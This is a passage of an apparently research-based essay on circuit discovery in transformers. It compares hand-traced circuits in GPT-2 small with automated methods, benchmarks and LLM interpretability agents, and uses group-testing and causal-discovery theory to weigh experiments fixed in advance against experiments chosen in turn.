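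Other researchers have used notebooks to reconstruct the order of experiments in a single discovery. Kulkarni and Simon used evidence from Hans Krebs's notebooks and from interviews to write KEKADA, a program that models how the biochemist discovered the urea cycle, the reactions by which the body makes urea, in 1932. KEKADA describes each experiment with its expected result, so it can recognise a surprise, propose explanations and choose further experiments. The model supports the idea that surprises can guide a whole investigation, but it covers one discovery and doesn't give the share of experiments that surprises prompted. Others later proposed a different model of the same discovery, so even a good notebook can leave the reasons for experiments open to dispute.

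In *Laboratory Notebooks*, the historian Frederic Holmes uses the notebooks of Krebs and the physiologist Claude Bernard to argue that historians should trace how thought, observation and experiment intertwine, and need not look for single moments of insight. If research usually works this way, an experiment may have several causes. Putting it in one class would make its origin look simpler than it was, which is a reason to be cautious about counting at all.

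A better count would need records that researchers made as they worked. Magas, in *Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks*, says that public collections of such records are still scarce and proposes a dataset of individual experimental attempts. Each entry would give the goal, any hypothesis, the observations, any deviation and the researcher's response. From the recorded deviations and responses, a reader could count how often a deviation led to another experiment instead of inferring it from the finished paper.

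## How much of these circuits do automatic methods recover?

A program can choose the next target from an earlier result by following a rule. Since 2023, researchers have built several programs that trace circuits without anyone choosing the individual experiments. Some test connections one after another, while others score every connection at once.

### Removing connections one at a time

ACDC, the algorithm by Conmy and colleagues that prunes connections from the output backwards, removes one permanently if

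D(G ‖ H′) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Here G is the whole model, H is what remains of it so far, and H′ is H without the connection being tested. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the second model's predictions are from the first's and is zero when they match. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit.

On GPT-2 small, this is a chain of roughly 32,000 tests, too many to do by hand but quick for a computer. One run on the name task, which did not separate queries, keys and values, took eight minutes on a single GPU.

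| Behaviour | What ACDC kept | Comparison with the circuit found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 68 of about 32,000 connections | All 68 are in the hand-traced circuit, and they cover all five of its component types |
| Indirect object identification, high threshold | 9 heads | All 9 are among the 26 in the hand-traced circuit |
| Indirect object identification, low threshold | 443 of 32,923 connections | They include negative name movers and previous-token heads, but also many heads outside the circuit |
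| Induction in a two-layer model | Part of a graph of 305 connections | It includes both induction heads and a previous-token head |

ACDC's greater-than result is precise, but it includes only about a quarter of the 262 connections in Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-traced circuit. Some of the missing connections may not matter, because the team built this version by connecting every component in one group to every component in the next.

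On the name task, the nine heads were enough to produce the right answer. It is unclear which classes they cover, because one appendix includes previous-token heads among them and another lists those heads as missing. ACDC never found the negative name movers when the team used the logit difference as its measure, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit looks like an improvement.

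ACDC is also likely to miss backup heads. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to do the task, and ACDC found only one of them. It removed the first head it tested because the second was still working, and then had to keep the second. In GPT-2 small, ACDC tests later layers first, and higher-numbered heads first within each layer. It therefore reaches six of the eight backup name movers before any of the three main ones, while the main ones are still working.

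The results depend heavily on the settings. To compare them, the team varied τ and recorded the share of hand-traced connections that ACDC found and the share of other connections that it wrongly kept. The table gives the area under each resulting curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Setting | Indirect object identification | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, values from a corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.853 |
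| The task's own measure, values from a corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.461 |
| KL divergence, values replaced with zero | 0.539 | 0.701 |

The 68-connection result came from one threshold, using the task's own measure. Over the whole range of thresholds, the method scored below chance with that measure. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have no known circuit for checking which settings to trust.

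### Scoring every connection at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the chain with an estimate. They used the gradient, which is the rate at which the measure L changes when a signal changes slightly. For a connection whose signal is e, the score is

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

This is the change in the signal multiplied by the slope, so it predicts what patching would do if L changed linearly. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection, and the researcher then keeps the connections with the largest scores. This method is called edge attribution patching. No score depends on another, so it is a battery that takes a single round.

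Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with ACDC on three tasks: the name task, greater-than, and completing the documentation of Python functions. Attribution patching matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three. On the name task, only six connections outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

The estimates are poor. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues call it surprising that a rough approximation to patching beats an algorithm that does the patching properly. They suggest using the scores to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest, which makes the procedure a battery followed by a chain. On the Python task, this worked better than the scores alone.

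A straight-line estimate fails where the measure has levelled off. Suppose L rises from 0 to 1 as a signal z goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The signal is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching lowers L from 1 to 0. But the slope at z = 3 is zero, so the estimate gives the connection a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by measuring the slope at several points. Their variant, which adds integrated gradients, blends the clean and corrupted inputs in different proportions and averages the gradients. If z in the example changes steadily with the blend, five steps measure the slope at z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is much closer to the true change of −1, and more steps would bring it closer.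 The five gradients don't depend on each other, so the method still needs only one round.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, including the name task and greater-than, the variant's circuits were at least as faithful as those from the simpler scores. Circuits built from true patching effects were sometimes better than either. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also warn against judging a method by how much its circuits overlap with a known one, because a circuit could contain nearly all the right connections and still fail if it lacks the one that carries the start year.

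### Learning which connections to keep

Both kinds of score treat each connection separately, although the effect of removing one can depend on which others remain. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjusted all the connections together. They gave the connection from component j to component i a number zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, so that component i receives

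Σⱼ [zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is j's output in the current run and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training changes only the z values, to keep the predictions close to the whole model's while pushing as many connections as possible towards 0. At the end, the program rounds each z to 0 or 1, and the connections at 1 form the circuit. The training is sequential, like ACDC, but again nobody has to interpret a result along the way.

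On a version of the name task with 30 sentence templates, edge pruning found a circuit as faithful as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer connections. On the greater-than task, its circuits were also clearly more faithful than those from ACDC or attribution patching. On a simpler name task with one template, it did better only for very small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues tested all the circuits on prompts they had not used to find them, which earlier comparisons had not done.

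The method also works on much larger models. For a logic task in CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million connections, it found circuits that matched the model's performance using about 1,500 of them, or 0.04%. ACDC would have needed nearly four million tests in sequence.

Edge pruning probably does no better at finding backup heads. Adding a backup head makes a circuit larger without making it more faithful, so training for a small, faithful circuit would tend to leave it out. Conmy and colleagues note that attribution patching doesn't solve the problem of interchangeable heads either. All these methods can recover the part of the name circuit that works in the intact model, but the researchers found the backup heads by first disabling the name movers.

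### A common benchmark

Papers on these methods used different prompts and measures, which made their results hard to compare. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, offers common tasks and a public leaderboard, with a private test set for the final scores. In its circuit track, each method produces a series of circuits, from very small ones up to the whole model. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, where 0 means that it does no better than a fully corrupted model and 1 means that it does as well as the whole model. The benchmark has two measures:

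CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. Suppose a method leaves out heads that lower the right answer's logit, so that its circuits score 1.2 at every size. Its CPR is 1.2, better than the whole model's 1, but its CMD is 0.2, because the circuits don't behave like the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what hurts its performance.

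Even CMD can give a method a worse score for finding harmful components, such as the negative name movers. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that methods that rank components by the size of their effect include strongly harmful ones in the smallest circuits. Those circuits perform badly, although the method was right about which components matter.

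In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported benchmark results for RelP, a method that changes how gradients pass backwards through the model. On Llama 3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. Gradient methods are therefore still improving, and they now work on models much larger than GPT-2 small. But these scores don't measure how much of the GPT-2 circuits RelP would recover.

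### What Goodfire found in the greater-than circuit

The methods described so far all search among a model's own components. The interpretability company Goodfire instead trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. This is a second network trained to imitate the MLPs using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Goodfire's version had nearly 590,000 features and a token accuracy of 59%, so it is an imperfect copy.

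The team then drew an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". This graph maps how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. They took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers, then ran about 100 prompts with other start years to see what these features do.

Many of the features promote later years, as the neurons in the original study do, but some act only for a narrow range of start years. One is active only for start years from 06 to 14 and mostly promotes years between 10 and 30. Another affects the output only when the start year is 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had left open whether the circuit computes a comparison or looks up memorised answers, and these features resemble a lookup table more than a comparison.

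The highest-ranked feature for the answer 18 is in layer 8, where the original study found no sign of a comparison. The two findings may be compatible, because the feature's score includes its contributions to later layers, and the original study showed that MLP 8 acts mainly through the later MLPs.

Goodfire also found features that the original study does not describe. One raises the probability of even years when the start year is odd. In ordinary text, it is active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". Another raises the probability of multiples of five. A third is active for start years below 27 and raises the probability of early years relative to later ones, which is mostly wrong for this task.

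Finding these features took much less work because it required none of the patching that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had done. But the evidence is weaker, because the team picked the features using one prompt, chose by hand which ones to describe, and relied on attribution scores rather than ablations. For several features, the scores did not match the text that activated the feature most. Goodfire suggests that using more prompts might remove some irrelevant features and give a circuit closer to the original.

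### From connections to explanations

A list of connections doesn't explain what the components do. Conmy and colleagues describe an early use of ACDC in which researchers traced how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". ACDC gave them a graph of important components, but they then had to examine attention patterns and patch particular routes to work out how information about the name reaches the end of the sentence. The hand-made analyses relied on the same kind of targeted experiments.

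AI agents can now attempt this part too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compares using a fixed set of experiments with letting the agent choose each next experiment. It tests Claude Opus 4.1 in both conditions on six published circuits, including the name and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small.

In the fixed condition, the team ran the logit lens, attention patterns and activation patching on ten prompts, using randomly chosen prompts as the patch source. Claude received all the results at once and described each component. In the other condition, Claude worked as an agent. It started with some logit-lens and attention results, proposed several hypotheses, chose further experiments, and repeated this until it was satisfied. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

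The agent did about as well as the fixed pass. A second model, GPT-5, judged both by matching their descriptions to the published ones. The team also devised a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well each system had sorted the heads into groups, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Fixed pass, average |
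|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent did better on two circuits and the fixed pass did better on three, but most of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. The test covers only attention heads, so it leaves out the greater-than circuit.

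This is the best evidence here that a battery can do as well as a chain, but it covers only part of a circuit analysis. The team gave both systems the list of components, so neither had to find the circuit. The agent also studied each component separately, so it couldn't use what it learned about one head to choose experiments on another. Wang and colleagues' main chain consisted of such choices. The matching test was also fairly easy, since the greater-than circuit has only two published groups and a random guess would be right half the time.

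An agent that studies a head alone can attribute other heads' functions to it. This happened in a run on head 9.9, one of the name movers. The agent concluded that the head picks out the person who hasn't acted yet and predicts that person's name. In Wang and colleagues' account, head 9.9 only copies the name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads steer its attention to the right name.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

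Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the name circuit. When the team asked about it without giving any experimental results, Claude correctly listed all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, but added some wrong heads to other classes. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the paper's terms. Memory could therefore have helped both systems and hidden a real difference between them.

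To test whether the systems relied only on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with shuffled versions of themselves. A system using only memory would do equally well at any noise level. Both systems got much worse once the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so they were using the evidence. Below that level they hardly got worse, either because they filled the gaps from memory or because the pattern was still visible through the noise. Guessing is a separate problem, because Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit but could often guess roughly how it worked from a single example.

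Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided famous circuits by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. They left out the two transformers that do the name task. Because the programs were known, so was the role of each of the 163 components. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the model. If the test fails, it proposes another, up to three per component. The team also ran a version that skipped the tests and kept the first hypothesis.

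| Model running the agent | Component's type correct | Component description (0 to 1) | Task identified | Task identified without tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 24% |

There were only five component types, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best score was only 0.59. Testing hypotheses added 1 to 14 percentage points to the share of tasks identified. This suggests that hypothesis tests are useful but that most of the answer comes from the first observations, at least in circuits that average two components. Khan and colleagues add that a correct first guess should still be tested causally before anyone accepts it as an explanation.

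Agents don't always run such a test when they are free to choose. On 31 of the tasks, the team compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent that had the same information but no set procedure. Each identified 76.7% of the tasks. But Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. HyVE did better at explaining the individual components.

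The team also tested HyVE on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The agents are unlikely to have memorised this circuit, because the paper describing it came out after their training data ended. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one correct and seven wrong, mainly because it treated logit lens signals as proof that a component mattered. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Claude's result shows that an agent can explain most of a real circuit without having seen the answer, provided it is told where the circuit is.

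## When does fixing all experiments in advance cost more than choosing them in turn?

ACDC tests connections one after another, while attribution patching scores them all in a single round. Comparing the two on GPT-2 doesn't show how much researchers generally lose by fixing every experiment in advance. Mathematicians have worked out this loss for several simpler search problems, but some of their assumptions don't hold for transformers.

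### Searching for a few faulty items

In the 1940s the US army had to screen large numbers of conscripts for syphilis, which few of them had. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from many soldiers and testing the mixture (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive one means at least one person is infected. Group testing is the general problem of finding k defective items among n with as few pooled tests as possible.

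T yes-or-no tests have 2ᵀ possible combinations of results, and each possible set of defective items must produce a different one. Any method for finding k defective items among n therefore needs at least as many tests as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible defective sets, which is roughly k log₂(n/k) when k is much smaller than n. Three defective items among 144 could be any of 487,344 sets, so finding them for certain takes at least 19 tests.

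Choosing tests in turn comes close to this limit. The tester pools half the items. A positive result means that half contains a defective item, and a negative result means the other half does. Halving 144 items down to one takes at most eight tests, so finding all three defective items takes at most 24.

A tester who fixes all the pools in advance can't narrow the search in this way. To be certain of the answer, the tester needs a design that separates every possible set of defective items from every other, including sets that would almost never cause confusion. That takes far more tests, but accepting a small chance of error removes much of the extra cost:

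| How the tester chooses the tests | Chance of error | Number of tests, for large n |
|---|---|---|
| In turn | None | About k log₂(n/k) |
| All in advance | None | At least on the order of k² (or n, if smaller); on the order of k² log n is enough |
| All in advance | Small | About k log₂(n/k) if k grows no faster than n^0.409, and more otherwise |
| In two stages | Small | About k log₂(n/k) |
| In two stages | None | 1.4 to 1.9 times k log₂(n/k) on average is enough |
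| In four stages | None | About k log₂(n/k) on average |

*Optimal group testing* (2019) settled how many tests a fixed design needs when a small error is acceptable, and showed that two stages can reach the lowest possible number. Two stages need only on the order of k log n tests even to guarantee finding all k defective items among n, which *A New Algorithm for Two-Stage Group Testing* (2019) describes as rather surprising. Looking at the results once, between the stages, therefore gives most of the benefit of choosing tests in turn.

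The two-stage method with a small chance of error starts by producing a list of k suspects that is nearly right. In the second stage, the tester checks each suspect individually and, at the same time, runs a few more pooled tests on the remaining items to catch any that the first stage missed. If tests are sometimes wrong, the tester has to check each suspect several times, as in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018).

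Pooling saves few tests when many items are defective. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that if at least 36.9% of the items are defective, no method that guarantees the right answer beats testing each item separately. The indirect object circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. By the same counting argument, finding 26 items among 144 takes at least 95 yes-or-no tests, so even a perfect pooling scheme would save only about a third of the 144 individual tests.

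Attention heads also violate the main assumption of group testing, that a pool tests positive whenever it contains a defective item. Ablating a name mover lowers the logit difference and ablating a negative name mover raises it, so ablating a pool that contains both may show no effect although both heads matter. A pool of name movers can also look unimportant because the backup heads take over. The bounds therefore show how useful a second round can be, but not how many tests a circuit analysis needs.

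### Working out which variables affect which

Learning a causal graph is closer to circuit analysis. The graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. Observation alone often can't determine the direction of every arrow, so researchers intervene by setting a variable from outside and watching which others change.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) considers experiments that can randomise any number of variables at once. For N variables, log₂N + 1 experiments, with the logarithm rounded down, are always enough. To plan them, the researcher can give each variable a different binary number. Each experiment corresponds to one digit position and randomises the variables with a 1 there. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one and leaves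 the other alone, which shows whether the first affects the second. If N is a power of 2, one variable's number is all 1s, so every experiment randomises it, and the researcher needs one more experiment that only observes. For any other N, the researcher can leave that number unused and doesn't need the extra experiment.

For 144 variables, this takes eight experiments, all of which the researcher can list beforehand. Choosing them in turn would not reduce that number in the worst case. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the worst case takes N − 1 experiments, or 143 here, whether they are fixed in advance or chosen in turn.

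The worst case is a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables. When there are fewer arrows, choosing experiments in turn can save a great many of them. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, start from a graph whose connections are known but whose arrow directions may not be, and count the interventions needed to find those directions. Their simplest example is a chain of variables, each connected only to its neighbours.

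Suppose 1,000 variables form a chain in which all the arrows point away from a single unknown source. Intervening on one variable shows which side the source is on. A researcher who chooses each intervention after seeing the previous result can therefore halve the remaining chain each time and find the source in about ten interventions. A list fixed in advance needs, in the worst case, a number of interventions proportional to the length of the chain.

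With two rounds, the researcher can intervene on every 32nd variable and then test the 31 variables in the gap that contains the source, for a total of about 62 interventions. Choo and Shiragur show that with r rounds, the worst-case number of interventions grows in proportion to r · n^(1/r), until r reaches about log₂n. Leaving out constant factors, this formula gives 1,000 interventions for 1,000 variables in one round, 63 in two, 30 in three and 20 in ten. The second round again brings by far the largest saving.

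Both papers assume that:

- no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones;
- there are no feedback loops;
- researchers have enough data to detect every dependence;
- effects show up in the data instead of cancelling out, a condition called faithfulness.

The first three mostly hold in a transformer. Researchers can record every component, information flows only forwards through the layers, and new prompts are easy to generate.

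Faithfulness can fail when components compensate for one another, as the backup heads do for the name movers. This matters because the proofs use the absence of a dependence as evidence that there is no arrow.

The theorems also mostly concern the direction of arrows, which researchers already know in a transformer. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that circuit-discovery methods typically take the order of components from the order of computation. At the level of heads and MLPs, nearly every earlier component can affect every later one through the residual stream. Researchers instead need to know which of these connections matter for the behaviour and how they combine.

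### How hard is it to find the best circuit?

Some circuit problems are hard for any procedure, whether it fixes its tests in advance or chooses them in turn. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that one such problem is NP-complete for MLPs. The problem is to find a set of at most u neurons that can by itself reproduce the network's output on a given input. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and none can unless P = NP, which is an open question.

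The same holds for finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output, and for finding a small set that produces a chosen output when patched. These problems remain hard even if the network is shallow or the standard kinds of approximation are allowed. Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is at least as hard as finding one that works on a single input.

An easier goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, but it may also contain many useless ones. A program can find one by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last neuron deleted. ACDC works similarly, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest this is why it often gives interesting results without finding the smallest circuit.

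It is also hard in general to check for redundancy, meaning whether a network still gives the same output after any k neurons are removed from a chosen set. The check becomes manageable when the set is small. GPT-2 small has 13 name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers in total, so a computer could test all 8,192 subsets of them. The full circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, which is why Wang and colleagues only sampled them when they tested completeness. But a researcher needs earlier results to know which 13 heads to check.

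These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They expect their results to apply to neuron-level searches in transformers, because transformers contain MLPs. A search over 144 heads is much smaller, but there are still far too many subsets to try them all.

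Even an exhaustive search might not give a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logic gates and counted the circuits that reproduced their behaviour perfectly. More than one circuit could fit the same behaviour, and each circuit could have more than one interpretation. The number of candidates grew too quickly for the experiments to cover them all, so the counts are minimums.

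### The cost of finding the backup heads

The backup name movers show what a fixed list would cost in a real circuit. They became visible only after the team had switched off three particular heads together. Someone who didn't know which heads to switch off, or how many, would have to cover these possibilities:

| Heads switched off together | Possible sets among 144 heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
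| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |

The chain that found them took 286 measurements in three rounds: one sweep over 144 heads, one joint knockout of the three name movers, and a second sweep over the other 141 heads. A fixed list that repeated the second sweep for every possible trio of heads would need almost 69 million measurements.

A better fixed list would need far fewer experiments. The residual stream is a sum, so one run of the model is enough to estimate how much every head adds directly to the logit difference. The researcher could then run the model once for each trio of heads in GPT-2 small, or 487,344 times. This is feasible, since it is about ten times the number of ablations that Olsson and colleagues ran on their small models. A model with 1,000 heads would have 166 million trios.

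Larger pools don't solve the problem. A random pool of 12 heads has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of containing all three name movers. A pool of 72 has about a 1 in 8 chance, but switching off half the model's heads would probably ruin its performance for other reasons. Switching off all of layers 9 and 10, where the name movers are, wouldn't work either, because it would also remove six of the eight backups.

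Redundancy causes this difficulty because it makes the effect of one component depend on another. With m interchangeable heads, experimenters must switch off all m to see that the model needs any of them, and the number of sets to try rises steeply with m. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates. But heads that do different things on ordinary text may do the same thing on a narrow set of prompts, so redundancy should be more common in circuit analysis than in the model's behavior as a whole.

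Choosing experiments in turn also requires a first experiment that finds something to build on. Ordinary knockouts could have missed much of the name movers' importance, because the backup heads would have compensated. The first sweep found the name movers because it used path patching on each head's direct route to the output, which avoided this problem.

The team took the last step because the knockout had surprised them, but a program could take it by following a rule:

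1. Patch every head's direct route to the output.
2. Switch off together all the heads whose patching lowers the logit difference by more than a set amount.
3. If the logit difference falls by much less than the first sweep predicts, repeat the sweep with those heads off.
4. Add any head whose contribution now exceeds a second set amount.

The researcher would have to choose both amounts and define "much less", but could do so before seeing any results. The program could also skip the comparison in step 3 and always run the second sweep, which would take 141 more measurements. They would then have fixed the procedure in advance, but not the choice of heads. Thinking of the rule is harder, because it makes sense only to someone who already suspects that heads can replace one another.

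### Why fix experiments in advance?

The main practical advantage of a fixed list is that all its experiments can run at once. During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories that pooled samples mostly used Dorfman's two-stage method, which needs more tests than the best schemes. Aldridge and colleagues say it was popular partly because it was simple and partly because PCR tests are slow, so every extra stage delayed the results. Choo and Shiragur make a similar point about research institutes, where scientists and technicians have to meet between rounds to agree on the next experiments.

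Whether a fixed list saves time depends on the length of these delays. A project takes roughly

rw + Tt/m

where r is the number of rounds, w is the time people spend on each round, T is the number of tests, t is the time per test and m is the number of machines. Suppose that each round takes a day of a researcher's time and each test takes a tenth of a second on one machine. The chain that found the backup heads would take three days, almost all of it human work. The list of 487,344 trios would take one day of human work and about 13.5 hours of computing, so it would finish first despite running 1,700 times as many tests. If a program makes the decisions instead, w is close to zero and the chain takes about half a minute.

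Fixing all experiments in advance can be the better choice when compute is plentiful and people are slow to choose the next experiment, as long as the list is short enough to run. It takes more resources than choosing them in turn when there are very many combinations to test, or when a program can choose the next experiment without waiting for a person.

Fixing experiments in advance also protects against false findings. The false positives that Gelman and Loken warn about can also arise in a circuit analysis. If a sweep covers 144 heads that all do nothing, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking important by accident, about seven will look important. A researcher who fixed the sweep in advance knows there were 144 chances of a false result and can set a stricter threshold. After a long chain of choices, nobody knows how many other tests the researcher might have run.

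Fixing the list in advance doesn't prevent false alarms, and a long list produces more of them. With 487,344 trios, even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would make nearly 500 look interesting by chance.

Gelman and Loken point out that the danger is also smaller when effects are large and measurements are precise. The main results in these circuits fit that description fairly well, since researchers can generate thousands of prompts and removing a central component often has a large effect. The risk is greater for components near a cutoff, such as the weakest backup heads, and for choices that more prompts can't settle, such as the measure or the kind of ablation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that the same behaviour can yield several circuit descriptions, depending on how researchers analyse it.

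Gelman and Loken don't recommend fixing everything in advance. They write of their own applied research that "our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time". *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024), a post about a workshop on interactive data analysis, treats forking paths both as a threat to significance tests and as part of the open-ended nature of such work.

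Gelman and Loken suggest that when new data are easy to collect, researchers explore freely first and then repeat the study with every choice fixed in advance. They describe a project by Nosek, Spies and Motyl on political attitudes and perception, in which the first experiment found a large, statistically significant effect. A repeat with a large new sample had a better than 99% chance of confirming the effect if the first estimate was right, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

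*An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) considers four remedies: fixing the analysis in advance, using a stricter threshold for significance, repeating the analysis under different reasonable choices, and giving up the usual framework of significance testing. Repeating the analysis is especially easy for circuits, because a program can rerun a sweep with another measure or kind of ablation and show which components stay in the circuit.

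Circuit researchers can also follow the two-step plan with little extra work. After exploring, they can write down the circuit, the measure and the score that would count as success, then generate new prompts and run the test once. New prompts from the same templates would expose components that passed by luck, but not an error built into the templates, such as averages that preserve the order of the names. The second test should therefore also use sentences with a different structure.

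## Would a broad battery fixed in advance have reached the same mechanisms?

A list of standard experiments written before each study began would probably have identified most of the important heads and MLPs, but it would less often have led to the explanations. It would have missed the backup name movers, and its success on modular addition would have depended almost entirely on whether it included a Fourier transform. Nobody has run such a battery for any of the four studies, so these are judgements about what the data would have contained.

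### Four batteries and their dates

Anyone who writes such a battery now already knows what the studies found. To limit that advantage, each battery below uses only methods published before the study began.

The papers' own references show how old most of these methods are. Hanna and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Clark and colleagues for attention patterns and the 2020 blog post for the logit lens. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Michel and colleagues on redundant attention heads. Path patching appeared only in November 2022, but Wang and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching that Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues that tracked when the game-playing system AlphaZero learned human chess concepts during training.

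| Investigation | Cut-off | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Early 2021 for the mechanism, end of 2021 for in-context learning | Plot every head's attention on ordinary text; ablate and patch every head; save copies during training and record the loss on every token |
| Modular addition | Mid-2022 | Plot every head's attention and every neuron's activation over all pairs of numbers; apply PCA to the embedding; ablate every head and neuron; save copies during training |
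| Indirect object identification | Mid-2022 | Plot every head's attention; apply the logit lens to every head and MLP; ablate and patch each one; score every head on repeated random tokens |
| Greater-than | December 2022 | The same as for indirect object identification, plus path patching between components, PCA and the logit lens on single neurons |

The cut-offs are partly guesses, because the teams did not publish the dates on which they started.

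### Induction heads

| Finding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some heads attend to the previous token, others to the token after an earlier copy | Reached | Both patterns are visible in attention plots |
| The first kind of head shapes the second kind's keys | In part | Patching would show an influence, but Elhage and colleagues introduced the measure that separates keys from queries and values |
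| In-context learning jumps as induction heads form | Reached | The saved copies contain both changes |
| In-context learning depends on induction heads in small models without MLPs | Reached | Ablating every head shows it |
| Smeared keys bring the jump forward | Missed | The test requires a new architecture |
| Many induction heads match more than one token | Missed | The original studies also underestimated this |

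Nanda told AXRP that the sudden formation of induction heads was "really weird, and unexpected". A battery could have shown that the change was sudden without anyone expecting it, but only with closely spaced copies of the model. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so roughly 50 copies fall between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, where the jump happened. They saved the larger models each time the number of steps doubled, so four of the six have only one copy in that range, at about 4.3 billion tokens. A battery run on copies saved at each doubling would have recorded the improvement but not how sudden it was.

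A battery fixed in advance would clearly have missed the smeared-key test, because Olsson and colleagues invented the architecture to test their explanation. After December 2021, anyone who had read the first paper could have worked out that one-layer models with smeared keys should learn induction, but no list of existing methods would have included the experiment. Without it, the argument would have been weaker, but the mechanism identified would have been the same, since the ablations already tie in-context learning to induction heads in the smallest models.

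### Did a Fourier transform belong in a 2022 battery?

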